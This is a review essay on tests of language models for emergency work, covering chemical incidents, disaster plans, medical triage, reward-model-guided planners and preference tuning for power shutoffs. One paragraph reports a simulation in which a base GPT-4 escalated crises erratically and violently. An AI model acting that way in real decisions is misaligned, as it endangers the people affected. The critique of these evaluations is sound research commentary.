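In *ChEmREF*, Surana, Ye and Swayamdipta (2025) tested six models on hazardous-material incidents, such as a chlorine leak near a populated area. The test follows the work of American responders, who look up what to do in the Emergency Response Guidebook, a printed manual of about 400 pages. The model must first identify the chemical from one of its names, codes or formulas, and then recommend a response. In a separate part, it answers 865 multiple-choice questions from online practice quizzes on chemical safety.

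GPT-4o, released in 2024, did best overall. It scored 68.0% at converting between common names and other labels, 52.7% on recommendations and 63.9% on the quizzes. All six models were much better at converting between formal notations (91.7% on average) than at handling the common names and identification numbers that people use at the scene (60.5%).

For the recommendations, Surana and colleagues asked separately about fire or explosion, health hazards, public safety, protective clothing, spills and first aid. GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer against the guidebook as 1, 0.5 or 0. Answers were often long and included information that nobody had asked for, which takes up time at an incident.

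Numbers such as evacuation distances received their own measure. If the guidebook gives $y$ and the model gives $\hat{y}$, the error is

$$\frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{y}$$

so a model that recommends 990 feet where the guidebook has 330 gets an error of 2. GPT-4o's average error was 2.0, and that of ChemLLM, a small chemistry model, was 120. A distance that is too short can't have an error above 1, because no distance is below zero. Averages this high must therefore come mostly from overestimates. Overestimates seem safer than underestimates, but evacuating three times the radius means about nine times the area, and the crews who knock on those extra doors are not at the leak. A few enormous overestimates could also hide some dangerously short distances in the average.

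The specialised models did not consistently outperform the general-purpose ones. Med42, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for medicine, scored 50.8% on recommendations, and the general-purpose Llama-3.1 of the same size scored 50.7%. ChemLLM scored 46.3% on recommendations, compared with 25.2% for the larger Phi-4, but scored 13 points lower than Phi-4 on the quizzes. Surana and colleagues conclude that training in a related field doesn't guarantee success in chemical emergencies. They did not test the models that Med42 and ChemLLM were built from, so their comparison doesn't measure what the specialised training added.

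The models also answered from memory, whereas a responder can consult the guidebook. In *Can Large Language Models Effectively Support Decision-Making in Sudden Emergencies?*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead gave models the rules. They assembled 1,179 test items on real-world emergency decisions, ranging from simple judgments to full emergency reports, and a separate collection of 3,406 emergency regulations. Their system draws on the regulations and constrains the model's reasoning, and they report that this made its decisions more reliable. A planner that follows the regulations would help a duty officer, but regulations often permit several courses of action, and an experienced manager uses judgment to choose among them.

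### An early claim of human-level plans

Goecks and Waytowich (2023), two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported in *DisasterResponseGPT* that language models' disaster plans were comparable to human ones. They put guidance from the Federal Emergency Management Agency into a chatbot's instructions and gave it one fictional case. An earthquake had caused a landslide that destroyed houses and blocked the main road into a small Californian city, and the hillside looked likely to slip again. The goal was to reopen the road with an excavation team, two search-and-rescue units with dogs, a medical team and a geotechnical team.

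Goecks and Waytowich compared plans made with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard with one written by a person. Each chatbot wrote three plans, and the user picked one and refined it in conversation. The researchers judged the final plans comparable because all of them addressed the main problems and mostly followed the required format. They describe no outside judges, scoring scale or simulation of the results, and the user's refinements had also shaped the models' plans.

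The plans had potentially important differences. The human plan had the geotechnical team assess the risk of another slide, whereas GPT-4's plan had the team stabilise the hill before anyone cleared the road. The human plan also sent one of the dog units into the city by another route to look for earthquake victims, while GPT-4's plan kept both units near the landslide. Which plan was better depends on how unstable the hill was and how many people were trapped in the city, and one invented case with one human plan isn't enough to decide that.

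### ChatGPT Health's errors at both extremes

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, which can delay life-saving treatment. Over-triage mostly wastes money and staff time. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, advises people how soon to see a clinician.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in one version with symptoms and history only and another with findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. For every version they varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as lack of insurance. This gave 960 responses. Three doctors set the right level of urgency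 from clinical guidelines and their own expertise. In half of the cases, only one level was right:

| Right level | Responses | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health matched the doctors 66% of the time across the four levels. Its answers tended toward the middle of the scale. It told 52% of the emergency patients to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. It told most of the patients who could have stayed at home to schedule a visit, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

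The 52% figure for missed emergencies received wide attention, but it covers only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it identified the emergency in all 128 responses. Including these would lower the share of missed emergencies to 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often the service misses emergencies among real users, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

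Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model identifies classic emergencies but struggles when the danger depends on how an illness will progress. In the asthma case, it identified a rise in carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but then cited the fact that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Flood planning poses the same difficulty because a road may be passable at the time of the request and under water an hour later.

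In the other half of the cases, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels, and 96% of ChatGPT Health's answers were acceptable. But when both the emergency department and a visit within 24–48 hours were reasonable, it chose the slower option 73% of the time. Playing down the symptoms in these borderline cases raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. The service also showed a banner with a crisis-line link for only 4 of 14 versions of scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and did so less reliably for the more serious ones.

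### How much the answer format matters

Ramaswamy and colleagues required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message and ask no questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, argue that these conditions caused much of the apparent failure. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested five other models on 17 scenarios of their own. The models chose the right triage level 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions, and 70.1% of the time with messages like those a patient might type and no restrictions on the answer.

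The clearest evidence concerns a single asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format:

| Model | Recommended emergency care, letter required | Recommended emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

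For three of the models, the letter format turned a correct recommendation into under-triage. But when Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the prompts published by Ramaswamy and colleagues, which also require a letter, the pattern reversed. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 versions of both the asthma and the ketoacidosis case, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in only 7 of the asthma versions and 9 of the ketoacidosis versions. The letter format alone therefore can't explain why a model fails, and the experiment doesn't establish why ChatGPT Health failed.

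The paper's title also overstates the overall result. Removing the restrictions raised accuracy by 6.4 points, but about 30% of answers were still at the wrong level. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models being tested, assigned levels to the free-text answers. They agreed with each other 94.7% of the time, but no clinician checked the levels they assigned.

### What a missed emergency costs

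A tool can agree with doctors more often than another tool does and still give unsafe advice more often. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 study, compared ChatGPT and two online symptom checkers with emergency physicians on 37 cases. ChatGPT with GPT-4 agreed with the physicians in 76% of cases and gave unsafe advice in 22%. Ada, one of the symptom checkers, agreed in only 62% but gave unsafe advice in 14%, because most of its errors were too cautious. With GPT-3.5, ChatGPT gave unsafe advice in 41% of cases and was never too cautious.

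Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, treat triage as a decision with two separate parts: estimating how likely an emergency is, and weighing the two kinds of error. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, and suppose that missing an emergency costs $k$ times as much as an unnecessary referral. Keeping the patient away from the emergency department has an expected cost of $pk$, and sending them there has an expected cost of $1-p$. Referral is the better choice when $pk > 1-p$, which rearranges to

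$$p > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

If a missed emergency and an unnecessary referral are equally harmful, a model should refer patients whose probability of having an emergency is above 50%. If a missed emergency is five times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 17%, and at ten times it is about 9%.

Yamin and colleagues studied how each model weighed missed emergencies against false alarms. Using cases written by Ramaswamy and colleagues, they asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. In the main analysis, 64 responses concerned clear emergencies and 512 did not. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in 48% of the clear emergencies and about 10% of the other cases. Three other models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, did so in 94–100% of the clear emergencies and 12–28% of the other cases.

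ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and made about 51 unnecessary referrals. A hypothetical model at the cautious end of the range would miss none and make about 143. On whether to send the patient to the emergency department, ChatGPT Health would agree with the doctors in 85% of cases and the cautious model in 75%. But if a missed emergency counts as five unnecessary referrals, ChatGPT Health's errors are equivalent to 216 unnecessary referrals, compared with 143 for the cautious model. The cautious model does better whenever a missed emergency is at least about three times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

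All of the models in the main comparison, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health, were good at judging which cases were more likely to be emergencies. Given one emergency and one other case at random, they assigned the higher probability to the emergency 95–99% of the time. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

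Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against over-referral explains much of the under-triage. But a change of priorities alone should have produced some extra false alarms, so something else must also have improved. They acknowledge that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow, even at the same false-alarm rate. They could not reproduce the service because OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions and safeguards. The 64 emergencies still come from the same two conditions. With a broader definition of emergency and 1,248 cases, the models ranked pairs of cases correctly 88–94% of the time.

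Models differed in how well they responded when the prompt stated how much worse one error was than the other. GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning switched on followed the stated weighting closely, Claude models moved in the right direction but not as far, and the weakest configurations hardly moved. When the prompt gave no weighting, the models' own weightings varied from moderately to strongly cautious, and Yamin and colleagues found no way for a clinician to predict them. A county that uses a flood planner could face the same problem. The planner will apply a weighting that nobody chose unless someone tells it how much worse it is to send an ambulance into deep water than to close a passable road.

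### Triage as the conversation unfolds

The cases so far give the model a summary of the patient, but a triage nurse has to gather that information by asking questions. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on conversations between nurses and patients, and asked them to rate the urgency at five points in each. A language model generated 425 of the conversations from real hospital records, and two clinicians wrote another 50. The models received the rules of the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

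Srirag and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{16}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which the model gives level $i$ and the correct level is $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two were independent. Rating a level 1 patient as level 5 counts 16 times as much as rating them as level 2.

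Given the complete hospital record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower on the conversations at every stage, and giving them more of the conversation barely helped. In a further experiment, the models could choose when to commit to a level, and three clinicians did the same on 50 conversations. The clinicians usually waited for the later exchanges and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Most models committed earlier. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.30, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.28 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.22.

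The models relied heavily on the first four turns, in which the patient explains why they have come. Removing these turns changed the scores, while removing later parts of the conversation made almost no difference. Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring. But when they moved the opening turns to the end, the scores returned to normal once the models reached those turns, so the content of the complaint seems to matter more than its position in the conversation.

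The models could pick out warning signs from later in the conversation and work out the main complaint without the opening turns, so they weren't simply overlooking the later information. Yet the four open models assigned less probability to the correct level as the conversation went on, typically ending at between a half and a sixth of the starting value. Letting the models reason at length before answering didn't solve the problem.

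The models erred in the same directions as ChatGPT Health. Every model under-triaged level 1 patients at every stage, and the models tended to place less urgent patients at level 2 or 3. They also agreed with one another more than with the correct answers, so a majority vote among them would not fix the errors.

The clinicians' near-perfect scores may partly reflect easy material. Real emergency departments have measurable rates of mistriage, and conversations generated from a record with a known triage level may make that level more obvious than real patients do. This makes the models' low scores harder to excuse. The low scores also suggest that the models' good performance in the analysis by Yamin and colleagues depended on receiving facts that were already selected and organised. Information about a disaster reaches a duty officer more as it would in a conversation, with a first report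 followed by corrections. A planner with this weakness might write a good plan for the first report and then fail to change it when a bridge closes.

A planner that has to rank patients or districts also needs to be consistent. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three models compare emergency patients two at a time and counted how often their choices were circular, such as putting A above B, B above C, and C above A. Llama's choices were circular least often, while Qwen's overall rankings changed least from one run to the next. Neither result measures agreement with clinicians, because a model can rank patients consistently and still be wrong.

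### What a test of preference tuning would need

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because they differ in size, original training data, fine-tuning and often reasoning training. ChatGPT Health also adds undisclosed instructions. Even between two closely related models, the result can depend on the prompting method. In DisasterBench, with chain-of-thought prompting, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a version of Qwen3-Max built for reasoning, scored 3.9 points higher than Qwen3-Max. With tree-of-thought prompting, it scored 1.7 points lower.

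In a before-and-after test of one model, the earlier version should already have gone through supervised fine-tuning. A raw pretrained model often fails to follow instructions at all, so it would score badly on DisasterBench because it would write its plan in the wrong format, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did. Researchers would then credit preference tuning with a gain that came from learning the format.

The method that Yamin and colleagues used would make such a test more informative, because preference tuning could change how well a model distinguishes emergencies from other cases or only how cautious it is. General labellers who like reassuring answers might make a model slower to recommend evacuation without affecting its estimate of the danger. A developer could probably correct that by stating in the prompt how serious each kind of error would be, but this would not repair the estimates if tuning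 had damaged them. The same before-and-after design would suit the few emergency systems that developers have preference-tuned, such as those for power shutoffs and public warnings.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight fictional countries in simulated crises. All five escalated conflicts at times, but GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without preference tuning or safety training, behaved more erratically and violently than the released models. This suggests that OpenAI's later training made GPT-4 calmer in a crisis. But the base model also lacked supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning may not explain the difference. The experiment also included no expert decisions, so it can't show whether diplomats would have made the calmer choices.

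## PlanCritic: a disaster-recovery planner guided by a reward model

*PlanCritic* (Burns, Hughes and Sycara, 2024), an early attempt to bring RLHF to disaster planning, combined GPT-4 with a conventional planning program and used a reward model to choose among candidate plans. The system met more of its users' requests with the reward model than without it, but the reward model had learned from a plan validator, and no emergency expert judged the plans. Another 2024 system, LEAP, did learn from experts, using the stated priorities of people who plan air missions to steer an existing planner.

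### From a request to constraints

A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, both written in PDDL. An extension called PDDL3 also allows constraints on what happens along the way. In PlanCritic, each constraint has the form

$$c = [\text{not}]\; t\; p$$

where $p$ is a statement about the world, $t$ is a condition on time such as "always" or "sometime", and "not" is optional.

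The test scenario is a waterway blocked by debris after a disaster. The goal is to reach a stranded ship and tow it to a dock. One vessel clears debris, but a scout vessel has to find any underwater debris first.

Suppose the user reads the planner's first plan and types "Don't remove any underwater debris". GPT-4 rewrites the request to specify that each of the two pieces of underwater debris in the scenario must stay where it is at all times. GPT-4 then turns this into two "always" constraints, and a small program corrects any invalid terms. A classical planner called OPTIC writes a new plan that reaches the original goal and obeys both constraints.

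The weak point is GPT-4's translation of instructions into constraints. If it wrote "sometime" instead of "always", the starting situation would already satisfy the constraint, and the new plan could remove the debris. The validator VAL would pass that plan because it satisfies the mistaken constraint. Burns and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to compare the plan with the instructions in ordinary language.

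### Searching for better constraints

The reward model is a small neural network that reads the plan one step at a time, together with one instruction, and estimates whether the plan follows it. With $n$ instructions $f_1, \dots, f_n$, a plan $P$ scores

$$R(P) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nu(P, f_i)$$

where $\nu$ is 1 if the model judges that the plan follows the instruction and 0 otherwise.

RLHF normally uses gradients, which show how a small change to each of a model's weights would affect its score. OPTIC has no trainable weights. Its adjustable settings are the constraints, which change only in discrete steps, such as from "always" to "sometime", so they have no gradient.

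Burns and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead. It makes copies of GPT-4's constraints and changes each copy at random, for example by negating a constraint, swapping an object or adding a new constraint. OPTIC generates a plan for each copy, and the reward model scores the plans. The algorithm then combines and changes the higher-scoring sets of constraints to produce the next generation. A later version used 20 candidates and at most three generations, and stopped early if a plan received a perfect score.

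Gradients were unavailable only because Burns and colleagues chose to optimise the planner's constraints. They could have trained a language model to write better constraints and rewarded it based on the resulting plans, much as Belcamino and colleagues trained one on VAL's output. PlanCritic uses a reward model but does no preference tuning, since neither GPT-4 nor OPTIC learns from a request and each search starts afresh.

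### Results of the user study

Participants expressed six set objectives in their own words, and Burns and colleagues compared the results with and without the search:

| Objective | Requests | Met with search | Met without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all underwater debris | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Make waypoint B unrestricted | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Get the scout to the end point before the debris vessel reaches the initial point | 6 | 6 | 2 |
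| Keep all vessels away from waypoint A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Make step 6 happen before step 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove all underwater debris and no normal debris | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 11 |

The search raised the success rate from 55% to 75%. (The paper's text gives 53% without the search, which doesn't match its table.) Four more requests succeeded overall, which equals the gain on the scout objective alone. Two of the three requests to avoid waypoint A succeeded without the search, but none did with it.

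The search fixed 8 of GPT-4's 9 failures and broke 4 of its 11 correct answers. With only 20 requests, this net gain of four could easily be luck. If the search were equally likely to fix or break an answer, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would occur about 39% of the time.

### Why near misses got through

In three of the four spoiled cases, the correct answer needed several constraints, and the search made one of them worse. The reward model accepted the new plan even though it completed only part of the task, such as removing one of two pieces of debris.

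Burns and colleagues trace this to the training examples. Each plan was paired with randomly chosen constraints, some that it satisfied and others that it violated. The satisfied and violated constraints were rarely similar, so the model had little training in distinguishing a complete job from a nearly complete one.

A search also makes such errors more harmful, because it selects plans with high scores whether or not the scores are deserved. The reward model in the later version was 75% accurate on held-out examples. If it wrongly approved a quarter of bad plans, about five in a group of 20 bad plans would look perfect, and the search would stop at one of them. RLHF limits this kind of error by penalising movement away from the reference model, but PlanCritic does not penalise abandoning GPT-4's constraints.

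It may even lose them at the start. As Burns and colleagues describe the method, every candidate in the first generation has a random change, so GPT-4's own version might not be among them. Keeping one unchanged copy would be a simple safeguard.

### A larger test without users

Burns, Hughes and Sycara revised the paper in 2025 under the title *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance*. They replaced the user study with 277 requests that a language model produced by rephrasing nine objectives. VAL checked each plan against a correct formal version of the objective.

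The system met 48% of the requests with the search and 32% without it. The search fixed 76 of the 187 failures, a much lower rate than in the user study, and made 34 of the 90 correct answers wrong, about the same rate as in that study. On a second problem, scheduling satellite measurements, the search raised success from 6% to 34%. These results are stronger evidence that the search helps, although the 277 requests were rewordings of nine objectives and so are less informative than 277 different requests.

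At least 25 of the 34 spoiled answers came from one objective, to have all vessels at the ship dock at the end of the plan. For this objective, GPT-4's constraints led to a valid plan in 28 of 30 cases, and the search reduced this to 3. Burns and colleagues attribute the failures to the longer plans that the objective requires. But OPTIC usually produced such plans from GPT-4's constraints, so it is more likely that the search lost the right constraints or the reward model failed to identify good plans. Without this objective, the success rates would be 52% with the search and 25% without it.

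Newer language models make fewer translation errors on simple goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of a video-game testing company. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given PDDL domain, and the models had to recognise this. The models were right 92–96% of the time.

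However, these goals described only the final situation, and constraints on the whole plan remain harder. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems, which often halved the success rate. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model tested, dropped by around 30%. Models did worse writing PDDL3 than plain PDDL, mainly because they made more syntax errors. They had to describe the whole problem formally, whereas PlanCritic starts with a correct description and adds only the constraints. Even so, the results suggest that a system like PlanCritic would need a way to catch bad translations.

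### Where the human feedback came from

People did not label the reward model's training data, although the original paper presents PlanCritic as a use of RLHF. A program generated constraints, OPTIC produced plans that satisfied some of them, and VAL confirmed which others the plans violated. A language model then rephrased the constraints in ordinary language. In the revised version, this process produced 22,250 examples. The reward model therefore approximates a plan validator for constraints written in ordinary language.

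Users gave feedback by typing requests that specified what PlanCritic should do, but the requests did not include judgments of which plan was better. The revised paper drops the RLHF label and calls the reward model a "specification adherence model", which is more accurate.

A plan can also follow a user's request and still be one an expert would reject. If a user asked to leave underwater debris where other vessels could later hit it, PlanCritic would give its highest score to a plan that complied, even though an emergency manager might think that plan reckless. PlanCritic's results therefore show progress in goal parsing but don't establish whether the plans were good.

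### LEAP and the priorities of air-mission planners

LEAP (Learning Expertise from Air-Mission Planners) started with experts' own priorities. Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues, in *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences*, built it around the Global Mission Scheduler, an existing program that plans cargo flights. The scheduler's plans were workable but often not what experienced planners wanted, and changing its code would have been expensive.

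For one mission, a plane had to collect cargo in Norfolk, Virginia, and deliver it to Djibouti. The scheduler produced four plans:

| Plan | Hours late | Crew | Quality of rest stops | Flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Augmented | Reasonable | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | Augmented | Preferred | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | Augmented | Reasonable | 43 |
| 4 | 4 | Basic | Undesirable | 44 |

An augmented crew can fly longer without stopping. An expert who cares most about punctuality would choose plan 3, one who cares most about rest stops would choose plan 2, and one who wants a basic crew would choose plan 4.

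LEAP asks experts some questions directly and also asks them to choose between plans. It represents their answers as a strict order of priorities, in which a less important feature matters only when the more important ones are tied. At first, all features have equal rank, and each counts as one vote. Suppose an expert prefers plan 3 to plan 2, but plan 3 is better only on lateness, while plan 2 is better on rest stops and flying hours. LEAP would have predicted plan 2 by two votes to one, so it lowers the rank of rest stops and flying hours. Preference tuning also uses comparisons like this one, but LEAP turns them into a list of priorities that an expert can read and correct.

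A strict order of priorities can lead to absurd plans. With flying time as the top priority, LEAP would delay cargo for days to save five minutes in the air. After experts objected, Yaman and colleagues added exceptions, such as ignoring a saving of less than half an hour if it causes a delay of more than 24 hours. LEAP uses cases where an expert reorders its ranking to learn when to make an exception. The expert can then set the exact thresholds.

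LEAP acts on the priorities by changing the scheduler's inputs or settings, not its code. For punctuality, it adds a deadline at the destination and extends it by six hours at a time until a plan is possible. Yaman and colleagues had to design each of these "nudges" by hand, which required detailed knowledge of the scheduler.

Yaman and colleagues tested LEAP on five missions with every possible order of four priorities. On three missions, the best plan was always one of LEAP's. On the other two, there was so little room for choice that LEAP and the unmodified scheduler mostly produced the same plans. Because they ranked the plans by the same priorities they had given LEAP, the test shows that the nudges work, but not that LEAP had learned an expert's priorities correctly. They also mention in-person evaluations with experts but give no detailed results.

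### Letting experts steer a search drone

A more recent system in the same vein, though not a direct successor, does report a test with emergency experts. For *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) asked ten people who work in public safety to direct a simulated drone search for a missing backpacker across 39 square kilometres of mountains. The experts marked places to visit or avoid, chose priorities such as trails or streams, and gave instructions such as "Go inside" an area they had drawn. From these inputs, the system, called RINAO, estimates the value of each square $g$ on the map:

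$$r_g = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_{g,k}$$

Here $\phi_{g,k}$ measures how strongly feature $k$ is present in the square, for instance how close the square is to a trail, and $w_k$ is the weight that RINAO infers for that feature. This is a reward model for one expert on one mission. A route planner then searches for a path that collects as much value as possible.

Ray and colleagues compared RINAO with a standard method that infers the weights from complete routes drawn by the experts. When experts chose between pairs of routes, RINAO's choices matched theirs 57% of the time and the standard method's matched 49% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. RINAO had a significantly lower error in predicting how experts rated 21 locations, but the error formula divides by each method's own uncertainty, which favours a less confident method. RINAO's clearest advantage was that it took about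 2 seconds instead of 14 and needed far less input.

The experts also named considerations that RINAO could not represent, most often peaks and ridges. LEAP has a similar limit because it represents only four features of a flight. Such systems can learn only about the features their designers included, however carefully they question experts.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does not learn a reward. Users choose which goals a classical planner must meet and can ask why some goals conflict. To answer, the system looks for the smallest sets of goals that cannot all be met together. In the paper's example, a parent who wants to cook dinner learns that this would mean cancelling the children's sports match. A similar system for the waterway could tell a user that leaving all the debris in place, floating and underwater,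 would make it impossible to reach the ship. The user would then decide which goal to give up, so the quality of the plan would depend on the user's expertise.

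## Preference tuning for power shutoffs, warnings and damage reports

Unlike PlanCritic, three recent projects tuned language models on preference pairs for emergency work. One model proposes which power lines to disconnect during a wildfire shutoff, and a power-grid simulator ranked the switching plans used to tune it. Another writes public warnings, and GPT-4o-mini wrote both the good and the bad warnings in its pairs. The third rates disaster damage from social media posts, and researchers created its pairs by correcting a model's explanations of damage. Emergency managers did not choose between competing decisions in any of the projects.

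Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the improvement in all three cases. Training on preference pairs brought voltages somewhat closer to their target but made no clear difference to the warnings. It also produced explanations of damage that people preferred, but it did not make the damage ratings more accurate.

### Disconnecting lines during a wildfire shutoff

A damaged power line can start a wildfire in dry, windy weather, so utilities sometimes switch lines off in advance. The remaining lines may then not carry enough power, and operators may have to cut off some customers (load shedding).

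Disconnecting another line can help because power divides among the available paths according to the lines' electrical properties, not their capacity. A low-capacity line can therefore overload while stronger ones have capacity to spare, and disconnecting it shifts its power to other lines.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained GPT-4.1-mini to propose these extra disconnections. They used a standard test grid with 118 buses (connection points), 186 lines and 54 generators. In each scenario, a simulated shutoff disconnects some lines, and the model may disconnect up to three more.

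The model first learned to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the disconnections with the lowest total cost:

$$\min\ \sum_{g} c_g P_g + \gamma \sum_{i} P_i^{s}$$

Here $P_g$ is the output of generator $g$ and $c_g$ is its cost per megawatt. $P_i^{s}$ is the unserved demand at bus $i$, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per megawatt of unserved demand. The solution must keep every generator within its limits and every line within its capacity, and the power entering each bus must equal the power leaving it. There are about a million ways to disconnect up to three of 186 lines, so solving the problem from scratch for many scenarios can take too long in an emergency.

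The optimiser uses the DC approximation, which simplifies the equations by treating every voltage as if it were exactly on target. Real grids run on alternating current (AC), and a plan that looks cheapest under the approximation can leave voltages too high or too low. Sometimes the full AC calculation finds no solution, which usually means the grid could not run that way.

Chehade and Zhu created 200 scenarios and used some for training and the rest for testing. The model reads a structured summary that lists groups of neighbouring lines, the lines the shutoff has taken out and how many more lines the model may disconnect. It answers with a short list of lines to disconnect or with "do nothing", and a program rejects any answer that breaks the format or the limit. The summary leaves out the grid's numerical details, so the model can't calculate the best plan and has to learn which disconnections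 tend to work on this particular grid.

### Ranking the plans by voltage

The DPO stage was meant to teach the model about voltage, which the optimiser ignores. The fine-tuned model wrote several plans for each scenario, and a simulator ran the AC calculation on every plan that passed the format checks. Each plan then received a penalty:

$$V_{\text{pen}}(y) = \kappa \sum_{i} \Big(\max\big\{\,\big||V_i(y)| - 1\big| - v_{\text{db}},\ 0\,\big\}\Big)^p$$

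$|V_i(y)|$ is the voltage at bus $i$ under plan $y$, as a fraction of its target, and $v_{\text{db}}$ is the largest deviation that carries no penalty. The constant $\kappa$ sets the scale of the penalty, and $p$ sets how heavily large deviations count. A plan with no AC solution received a large fixed penalty. When the penalties for two plans in the same scenario differed by more than a set amount, the plan with the lower penalty became the preferred answer. This gave 440 pairs.

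The pairs put a verifiable reward into the form that DPO requires, and no grid operator judged any of the plans. The model might have proposed either plan in a pair, so the training targets its real mistakes.

The choice of penalty matters, though. Chehade and Zhu set $\kappa$ and $p$ to 1 and the deviation allowed without penalty to zero, so the penalty is the sum of all deviations from the target. Suppose one plan leaves three buses at 0.95, 0.98 and 1.01 of their target voltage, for a penalty of 0.08, and another leaves them at 0.97, 0.99 and 1.00, for a penalty of 0.04. DPO would train the model to favour the second plan. But grid operators commonly tolerate deviations of about 5%, and with that tolerance both plans would score zero. Some of the pairs may therefore have trained the model on differences that don't matter to operators.

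### Results after each stage

Chehade and Zhu compared the model at each stage with a small neural network that had a single hidden layer and learned from the same optimiser solutions:

| Model | Plans with no AC solution | Optimiser's cost measure | Typical voltage penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, untuned | 50.0% | Higher than after tuning | Not compared |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 6.7% | Lower | Higher than after DPO |
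| After DPO | 6.7% | About the same as after fine-tuning | Lowest |
| Small neural network | 3.3% | Usually low, occasionally very high | Higher than after DPO |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for the whole drop in failures, even though the optimiser it imitated does not model voltage. DPO then lowered the median voltage penalty without raising costs, as it was designed to do. It barely improved the worst cases and did not change the failure rate, although plans with no AC solution carried the largest penalty.

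The failure rates match 15, 2, 2 and 1 out of 30 scenarios, so the difference between the language model and the small network may be a single scenario. The voltage comparison covers only scenarios that all three trained models solved. The penalties on the published chart run from about 0.5 to 0.8, an average deviation of less than 1% across 118 buses, so the improvement doesn't show that DPO prevented any dangerous voltages.

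It is also unclear how much the plans would help customers. The cost measure combines generation costs with load shedding, and Chehade and Zhu don't report load shedding separately. They also don't report how the optimiser scored on the test scenarios, or what disconnecting nothing would have scored. Disconnecting the wrong lines can make a grid worse, so the untuned model's choices may have caused some of its failures, and a system that never disconnected a line might have scored better than the untuned model.

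Given the small network's results, it is unclear what a language model adds. Chehade and Zhu point out that operators could talk to it in ordinary language, but their experiments gave it structured summaries, which a conventional program can also read.

They also describe a simpler way to use the simulator, called best-of-$N$. The model writes $N$ plans during the emergency, the simulator scores each one, and the operator receives the best. They report no results for it, though it is the natural method to compare with DPO. If the AC calculation is fast enough to run during a shutoff, choosing among several plans might improve voltages as much as DPO did, and it would also check the plan the operator is about to carry out.

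### Good warnings and deliberately bad ones

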